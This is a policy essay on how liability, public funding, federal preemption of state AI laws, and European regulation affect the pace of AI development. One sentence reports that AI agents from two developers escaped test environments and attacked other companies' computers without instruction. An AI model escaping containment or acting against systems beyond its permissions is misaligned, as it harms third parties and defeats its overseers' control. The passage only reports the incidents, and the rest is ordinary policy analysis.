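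Not all insurers have adopted the exclusions. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the market was split, with most insurers' policies still not mentioning AI. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping AI insurable. Doyle also said that there had been very few claims so far.

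These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI. A manufacturer that loses cover for its inspection system has to bear the risk itself, buy a special policy or keep its human inspectors. So the exclusions are more likely to slow deployment than development, and the effect may not last. Lyons compares them with the exclusions for hacking that insurers introduced about 20 years ago, which led to a large market in separate cyber insurance.

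Outsiders can't easily tell whether liability has changed any frontier developer's plans, because a company that drops a product on its lawyers' advice has little reason to announce it. Westinghouse and GE, by contrast, told Congress in public which reactors they would stop building. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' computers without instruction. Saini describes these incidents but reports no resulting change of plans at either company.

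Refusing AI developers a cap on liability would probably slow them much less than it would have slowed the reactor builders:

- After a reactor accident, it would be obvious where the radiation came from. After a loss involving AI, a court might have to divide the blame among the developer, the business that used the model and the person who gave it instructions, so the developer may expect to pay only part of the bill.
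- Westinghouse and GE had large businesses outside nuclear power to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI, and a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Google has more to lose, so unlimited liability should weigh more heavily on it.
- The suppliers that threatened to abandon nuclear power earned little from it. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, earns most of its revenue from them and would be unlikely to leave over a remote risk of lawsuits.

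A disaster could change this quickly. If a court ordered a developer to pay billions of dollars for harm its model had caused, lenders and business customers might refuse to deal with other developers until those developers had insurance or a cap on their liability. Congress could then slow the industry by doing nothing, which would be hard while funding continues.

### When uncertainty is a brake

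Unclear rules slow a technology most when companies can wait without falling behind competitors. The International Seabed Authority gives each exploration contractor exclusive rights to its area, so a contractor can delay its surveys without losing the nodules to a competitor. That helps explain why many contractors cut their spending while they waited for mining rules. Driverless taxi companies had no such protection, and one that waited for Congress to set rules would have found Waymo already established in the best cities.

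A company may also have to wait because its suppliers or investors will not go ahead. Duke Power was willing to build nuclear plants without a cap on liability, but it needed hundreds of suppliers and thousands of investors. A company with one rich owner, such as Waymo, is harder to slow this way.

A known deadline can make companies wait or hurry. Medical device makers gain by waiting for FDA guidance if they expect it soon. The Price-Anderson Act's expiration date gave reactor builders a reason to hurry, because reactors already licensed or under construction would keep their liability protection even if Congress let the law expire. If a proposed licensing rule for AI models exempted existing ones, developers would likewise have a reason to release models before it took effect.

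Frontier developers meet few of the conditions for waiting. They have close rivals and do not need permission to release a model. If a rule blocks one product, they can use much of their computing equipment for other work, although they cannot recover what they spent on training the blocked model. Doubt about which state AI laws will survive is therefore more likely to delay a hospital or bank that wants to use AI than the company that builds the model.

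## Public money in AI, then and now

Frontier developers can keep working under unclear rules because private investors keep funding them. AI researchers had few private backers from the 1960s to the 1980s, when a handful of government agencies paid for most of the work. Some of that work stopped when the agencies lost patience and cut funding.

### A field with few sponsors

The field started with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped organize it. IBM's interest then declined. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes an internal IBM report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI. In 1962 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office for computing research, and it provided most of the country's AI funding for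 the next three decades. The main recipients were MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so exposed to cuts in public funding: a few well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that anyone could sell. Machine translation was hit first. In 1966 a government panel published a damning review of the field's progress, and American funding for it dried up.

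### The cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council had helped fund a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. By the early 1970s it was worried that AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised, and it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. The council said it wanted an unbiased view, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Haigh writes that it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain functions, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that would unite the two.

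Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh as a researcher in 1971, gave a talk in 2019 called *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, in which he blamed the report for a drastic reduction in AI funding in Britain and around the world. Only a few British universities kept up the research, and public money did not return on a large scale until the government's Alvey program began in 1983. Edinburgh might have struggled anyway, because its AI researchers had fallen out so badly that the university considered splitting the department. Still, Britain is the clearest case of a government slowing AI by refusing to pay for it, since no company or charity took the council's place.

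The worldwide part of Bundy's account is more doubtful. Haigh points out that American funding was already changing for other reasons. Congress restricted the military to research with a direct military use in 1969, and applied a similar rule to DARPA specifically in 1973. DARPA's budget, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and asked other laboratories for quicker results. But the National Research Council found that AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" when the demands for results began.

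Speech recognition is the clearest example of how a funding cut affected one line of AI research. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and planned to continue for another five. A Carnegie Mellon program came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA and the researchers had never agreed on how to test it. Some DARPA managers judged the project a failure, and the agency canceled the second five years. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

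IBM carried on in the meantime and hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. Their program at IBM had a vocabulary of 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. A person says a sentence in a few seconds, so computers had to become roughly a thousand times faster before anyone could use the program for dictation. If computing speed doubles every two years, that takes about 20 years. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released its first dictation program for continuous speech in 1997, about 20 years after their work at IBM. Eight more years of DARPA grants might have improved the method, but they would not have made computers fast enough much sooner.

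Weak computers also held back the rest of the field. Roland reports an estimate that the human brain performs 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, while a computer of the late 1970s managed about 2 × 10^7, or one fifty-billionth as many. Yet membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, and Haigh concludes that the supposed first "AI winter" never happened. Membership is a poor measure of progress, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. The cuts probably delayed robotics and British research by years, and they steered other American researchers toward military applications. But even with generous funding, weak computers would have kept AI far from its goals.

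### The bust of the late 1980s

DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. Federal funding for AI research, including this program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Companies also invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said its expert systems for configuring orders saved it more than $40 million a year.

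Most customers could not repeat DEC's success. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that companies bought expert systems to replace specialists, then had to hire other specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC itself had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. The market for computers built to run AI software had collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up with them.

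DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. It later moved its computing research toward scientific simulation, and Maas counts this shift among his cases of abandoned technology. Federal spending on AI was still higher in 1988 than in 1987, so the government did not start the slump. It withdrew at about the same time as private investors and for much the same reason, so it is impossible to say how much of the slump its withdrawal caused.

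Much of the research continued under other names. Researchers on neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's AI models, called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Later projects built on DARPA-funded work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, though a change in the rules on patenting algorithms explains part of the increase. In South Korea, AI funding and publications grew steadily through the slump.

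### Who pays now

The American government's share of spending on computer research had been falling long before the bust. Roland puts it at about two-thirds in the 1950s, half in 1965 and 15 percent in 1979. The personal computer then created a mass market, and the companies competing in it eventually spent far more on research than the Strategic Computing program did.

AI has now gone much further in the same direction. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The AI laboratories also raise their own money. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and Anthropic $30 billion, though some of this money will pay for computing that also appears in the larger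 companies' figures.

The federal government reported around $3 billion a year in AI research funding in the mid-2020s, though that figure may leave out some classified and applied work. Adding DARPA's entire 2026 budget of $4.3 billion, which covers every kind of technology, would still bring the total to less than $8 billion, so $10 billion is a generous upper estimate.

Comparing research grants with the companies' capital spending makes the public share look too small, because the companies use most of their data centers to serve customers, and Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. The second row of the table therefore assumes that a tenth of that spending supports AI research, which is a deliberately low guess.

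| Private spending counted, 2026 | Amount | Public share if government spends $3 billion | Public share if government spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by the four companies | $730 billion | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of it | $73 billion | 4% | 12% |

Every figure in the table is below the 15 percent of 1979 because private spending has grown much faster than federal spending. The federal government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988 (about $760 million in today's dollars), at the height of the Strategic Computing program. It now spends roughly four times as much, after adjusting for inflation.

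### What public money still buys

Public funding can matter a great deal even as a small share of AI spending if it pays for things that companies would not buy. The National Research Council argued that federal money was critical to AI in its early decades because it supported risky research for long periods and trained people. DARPA grants created university centers whose graduates taught elsewhere and founded companies. Universities still train most of the researchers AI companies hire, and federal grants pay for many of their doctoral students.

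Governments also pay for several things closer to the AI industry:

- The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. This mainly affects location, since the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and would probably keep coming from there without the subsidy.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a pilot program that gives academic researchers access to computers and AI models, partly donated by companies. Few universities could afford enough computing power on their own to study large models.
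- In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it paid out the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 0.1 percent of what the four large companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

Only the first of these comes close to the scale of private spending, and the government is spreading it over several years.

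### Cuts to science since 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to reduce federal support for science. It proposed cutting the NIH's budget from about $48 billion to about $27 billion for the 2026 budget year, according to *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF. Congress kept the budget close to its existing level, but the administration could cancel grants without waiting for Congress. ITIF cites reports that the administration had ended more than 2,100 NIH grants, worth about $9.5 billion, by May 2025. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, counts more than $3 billion in approved grants that the administration cut or froze at the NIH and the NSF that year. The totals differ widely, probably because a grant's full value includes money its holder has already spent.

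No study appears to have measured an effect on AI. Any effect would be hard to detect so soon, because a university that admits fewer doctoral students in 2025 will not produce fewer graduates until about 2030. Frontier companies might also mask the damage for a while by hiring researchers who would otherwise have stayed in universities.

Medicine has a longer record. In 2025, four economists, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, asked what would have happened to drug discovery if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller. They used the scores that expert reviewers gave to grants the agency awarded from 1980 to 2007. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that a smaller budget would have cut the lowest-rated 40 percent of the funding first. The economists then looked for links between those grants and the patents on 557 new drugs approved between 2000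 and 2023, according to the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

More than half of the drugs had a connection to research that the NIH would probably have cut, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. The delay between grants and drugs was long, with about 18 years between the midpoints of the two periods. A government that made the cut in 1980 would have saved money at once, but voters would have seen little difference in their pharmacies for a decade or more.

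The result does not mean that half the drugs would never have existed, because companies can cite studies they didn't need, and another scientist or funder might have made the same discoveries later. The reviewers' scores also give only an estimate of which grants the NIH would have dropped under the cut. But drug companies spend heavily on their own research and still drew on public science, so AI companies may depend on universities more than the table of spending suggests.

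The history of neural networks supports that view. Researchers revived them in the 1980s, when most AI specialists had dismissed them, but they did not transform the industry until the 2010s. A company looking for a return within a few years would have had little reason to pay for that work. The dependence may be weaker now, because frontier companies employ large research teams and can test ideas on larger computers than any university owns. If those companies no longer need universities for new ideas, cuts to academic research would harm AI much less than they would harm medicine.

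### The federal backstop

In November 2025 the argument about public money shifted from research to data centers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in AI infrastructure. With a backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. On $250 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves the borrower $2.5 billion a year.

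Friar withdrew the remark within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop (Dataconomy, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of the country's five or more frontier companies failed, others would take its place. Officials told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

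Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied wanting government guarantees for the company's data centers, but OpenAI had recently sought a different kind of help. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) notes that the company had asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centers. In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it planned to support AI companies through tax incentives and loan guarantees.

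On the same day, the Department of Energy closed a loan to restart a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans*. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the plant's electricity. More loans for power followed in 2026:

- In June the department offered $17.5 billion to help build ten large reactors (Walton (2026), in *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*).
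- In July it lent up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centers are driving up demand (Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*).
- In October it announced $10.1 billion in loans to two power companies for 3.7 gigawatts (Walton (2026), in *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*).

The government refused to guarantee the buildings but lent money for the electricity they need. These loans also serve households and factories, so they are only partly a subsidy for AI.

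Private companies have meanwhile discussed a backstop of their own. In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for an Ohio data center campus that OpenAI wanted to lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). OpenAI needed help because it was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating. The guarantee would be about as large as the Department of Energy loan office's total available funds, which are $250 billion according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*.

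Nvidia was also considering $350 billion in financing for chips, and critics called the plan circular (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia would be helping a customer borrow money to house Nvidia's own products, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt Nvidia twice. The government was involved even here, because it controlled the site's power supply and the commerce secretary was helping to decide who would get it (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*).

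The refusal has not visibly slowed the industry. In January 2026 the four large technology companies were planning to spend about $640 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and by October their forecasts had risen by at least $80 billion. But those companies can pay for much of their construction from profits, so their spending is weak evidence of what a federal guarantee would have done for OpenAI. With one, OpenAI might have borrowed earlier and more cheaply, and built more. Lenders may also expect the government to step in during a crisis despite what officials said in 2025, much as reactor owners may expect a rescue after an accident.

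### Five years without public money

If the American government stopped all its AI spending in 2027, including research grants, computing for universities, chip subsidies and contracts, frontier companies would probably release much the same models until at least 2030. At the growth rate of late 2026, the four large companies add $10 billion to their annual spending about every eight days, so they could replace the lost money almost immediately. Money is also not their tightest limit. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data center capacity.

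Private donors and states replaced the federal money for stem cell research only after a few years, and only in some places. AI companies would not have to wait for donors, but they would have little reason to replace all the government's funding. University laboratories would shrink first, starting with those outside the richest institutions. Research that gives no company an advantage would suffer most, including some independent work on how AI systems fail. Withdrawing public money could therefore slow research on AI's risks more than it slows the development of AI models.

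Without subsidies, chip manufacturers would build fewer plants in the United States and more abroad, and AI developers would keep buying from Taiwan. The armed forces and other agencies would deploy AI more slowly if they could not pay for it.

Ending the energy loans would hurt the companies sooner than ending research grants would, because the companies can raise money faster than they can find electricity. Most of the new reactors would not start running for at least five years anyway. The October loans could add capacity earlier, but only 3.7 gigawatts, little more than a third of what the Ohio campus alone would use.

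The supply of trained people would begin to fall at the end of the period, when the first smaller classes of doctoral students graduated. Companies could respond by hiring from abroad, if immigration rules allowed it, and by training more people themselves. Any loss of new ideas would come later, and if the NIH study is a guide, some of it would take more than a decade to appear. Withholding public funding would therefore do little to slow AI before 2032, but it might hurt a government's chances of leading the field in 2045.

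This estimate assumes that private investment continues. AI still depends on expensive computers, and a few organizations still do most of the leading work. Haigh named both among the weaknesses of the early field, though the sponsors are now investors and technology companies. The researcher Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the current boom with the expert systems boom and warns that a bust affects research funding as well as commercial investment. If investors withdrew, some laboratories might stay open only because of public grants, as some did in the 1970s, and the refusal to guarantee data center debt might determine which half-built campuses were finished.

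## State AI laws and the fight over preemption

Frontier AI developers can do without public money, so most of the debate about withholding regulation and funding has been about regulation. Since May 2025, the White House and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed any of their proposals. States have kept writing their own laws, and Frazier and Thierer expect the resulting patchwork to deter investment and help China. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, so their prediction can now be compared with almost a year of experience.

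### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law on AI for ten years, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. Later drafts shortened the moratorium to five years and spared "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other product. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

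Bullock's main objection is that the moratorium would have wiped out a very broad class of state law without replacing it. When Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services in 1978, it left them free to regulate airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. Bullock argues that a similar moratorium in the early days of electricity would have left the federal government licensing electricians.

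Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the preemption measure.

### The executive order and the House draft

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On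 July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law, a dispute that only a statute or a court could settle.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois,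 and California's requirement that developers summarize their training data.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but argued that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

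### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in 2024. It covered AI systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Developers would have had to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry feared that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

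Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional discrimination while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general because legislators were already rewriting the law.

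Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It mostly requires companies to document automated tools that materially influence decisions about consumers, and to tell people about their use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new law's starting date as January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. A delay seems likely, because the suspension also covers the new law and the attorney general does not plan to enforce it before writing detailed rules, according to LawFuel.

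The White House was only partly responsible for Colorado's retreat. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it in August 2025. An analysis on LexBlog attributes most of the substance of the retreat to business pressure and the governor's working group, and its faster conclusion to the federal lawsuit. Since the original law never took effect, nobody knows whether companies would have left Colorado over it.

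### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. States could not impose new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. They would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for minors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, noted that its sponsor still listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones it would displace. If a court struck down the federal duties, according to the post, the preemption would survive alone. Another group wanted the state laws to last until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. In either case, a gap between state and federal rules would have recreated the moratorium on a smaller scale.

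On November 19 Trahan published a revision with "floor preemption", which means federal law sets a minimum. A state rule that protects people more stays in force, and a weaker one is overridden. A state law requiring incident reports sooner than the federal deadline would be an easy case, but a state that asked for later but more detailed reports might have to defend its law in court.

Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* lists two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Neither would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a September draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold,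 2026) reported that people following the talks thought this draft was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest requirements. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns.

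The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly or costly incidents. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
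| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute usually favors free markets, but its report calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

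Developers don't publish what compliance costs them, but a rough upper estimate is $25 million a year, enough to employ 50 people full-time at $500,000 each including overhead. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, that is a significant expense, at 5 percent of revenue. The four large technology companies together spend that much on buildings and equipment every 18 minutes. Fifty people is probably too many, because the largest developers had already promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and one framework can satisfy several states.

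### The claim that a patchwork will strangle AI

Opponents of state AI laws usually start with the number of bills. By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561, according to *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, an article from the think tank FREOPP. It predicts that most of the bills would hinder American developers without making anyone safer. In testimony for a hearing titled *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer compares allowing a patchwork of state laws to the United States shooting itself in the foot at the start of a race with China. Thierer worries most about California and New York, whose rules can shape the national market.

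*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes a legal version of the argument. Courts have long held that the Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade across state lines, even where Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy conclude that states cannot treat Congress's inaction as permission to write sweeping AI laws. If courts accepted this and Congress still passed no law, there could be neither federal nor state rules. None of the three frontier laws has yet been overturned on this basis.

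The reply is that few bills become law and few of those laws concern developers. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment. Twenty-two states had restricted AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 had passed rules on AI in political advertising. Sixteen had set up bodies to study AI, and 15 had created programs to fund research. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos had not arrived. Two months later, Bullock wrote that the state laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers.

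Both judgments came before SB 53 took effect, and conflicting laws could still appear. Fu and Phillips-Robins mention bills in California and Nebraska that would have required audits or performance tests of AI systems that make important decisions. Complying with different tests in a dozen states would cost far more than giving them all the same document.

### Whether any model was late

No frontier developer appears to have delayed a model, kept one out of a state or moved its laboratory because of a state AI law. The closest thing to a test of SB 53 came a few weeks after it took effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). People were already using the model when the dispute began. xAI sued to stop California from enforcing its law on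 training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)), but did not withdraw its product from the state.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The restriction applied everywhere.

AI companies would have had a strong motive to disclose any delay caused by state laws, even though companies sometimes conceal why a product is late. Much of the industry wanted Congress to preempt those laws, and one postponed model would have been a better argument for preemption than a count of 1,561 bills. Reactor builders in the 1950s, by comparison, named the plants they would stop building. Small delays, such as a week spent finishing a safety report, could still have gone unnoticed, and it may be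 too early to identify companies that decided not to enter the field.

### Delayed releases in Europe

Europe offers better evidence that law can postpone an AI product, since several companies have released products there late or not at all.

| Product | Opened in the US | Opened in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
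| Anthropic's Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Meta's license excludes the EU | Unpredictable regulation, according to Meta |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

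When a company or regulator gave a reason, it mostly concerned privacy or competition law, which is not specific to AI. The European Union's AI Act played little part because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time, five days after those duties began.

Apart from Meta's, the European delays lasted about three to ten months, and they affected deployment. In every row of the table, the company had finished the product and Americans were using it, so its engineers had no reason to stop. If delays in the European Union, which has about 450 million people, did not slow the development of these products, three states with 72 million people are unlikely to do so by closing their own markets.

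A strict state privacy or child safety law could also unintentionally lead a company to withhold one feature in that state, as Apple did in Europe, while still selling its models as usual.

### Why a model differs from a car

The authority that controls a street can refuse to let driverless taxis use it. Each place that stays closed reduces the number of trips a company can offer, and the company may have to repeat its test driving wherever local rules require it.

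A developer trains a model once and can serve every state from the same data centers. A safety framework written for California can also be used in New York, so extra states add little cost if their requirements are similar, as they mostly are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments are converging on published safety frameworks.

A developer would also gain little by leaving a strict state. California, New York and Illinois have 21 percent of the American population, about the same as the upper estimate for the share of the country closed to driverless taxis. A company with $500 million in revenue, all of it American, would earn about $105 million in those three states. Even if half of that went on running the model, leaving would mean giving up more than $50 million to avoid a compliance bill of at most $25 million. Waymo can send a car it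 cannot use in New York to Denver, but an AI company can redirect its computing power in a similar way only while that power is so scarce that other customers are waiting for it.

A single strict state matters more for AI than for cars. If California required a long safety test before release, a developer could in theory release its model everywhere else first, as companies have done when launching later in Europe. But losing an eighth of its American customers for months would be expensive, and many of its own staff and business clients are in California, so the developer might well delay the model nationwide. The original New York bill and California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms and which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to such a requirement than any law in force. State laws have had little effect so far because none is this strict, and stricter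 ones could slow AI considerably without any vote in Congress.

Models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are even harder to exclude, because anyone can download them in one state and run them in another.

### When Congress has preempted the states

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has usually done so to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to use expertise that only the federal government had.

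Car emissions show how state regulation can lead an industry to seek a federal standard. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s. Manufacturers opposed federal rules until New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits, then asked for a national standard. Congress authorized one in 1965 and preempted state standards in 1967, except that California could seek a waiver. Carmakers had decided they could accept two standards but no more.

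Genetically modified food belongs to the second group. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on it. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred such state rules and substituted a much weaker federal one. About half the states had been considering similar measures, and most experts thought the food posed no added risk, so Vermont's rule had few defenders in Washington. Nuclear power and medicines belong to the third group, because few states could employ enough specialists to judge a reactor or a drug.

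In nearly all these cases Congress replaced the state rules with federal ones. It tended to act when conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but were not yet entrenched, and when the industry preferred one federal regulator to 50 state ones. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress cannot just forbid states to legislate, and must regulate private conduct to preempt state law.

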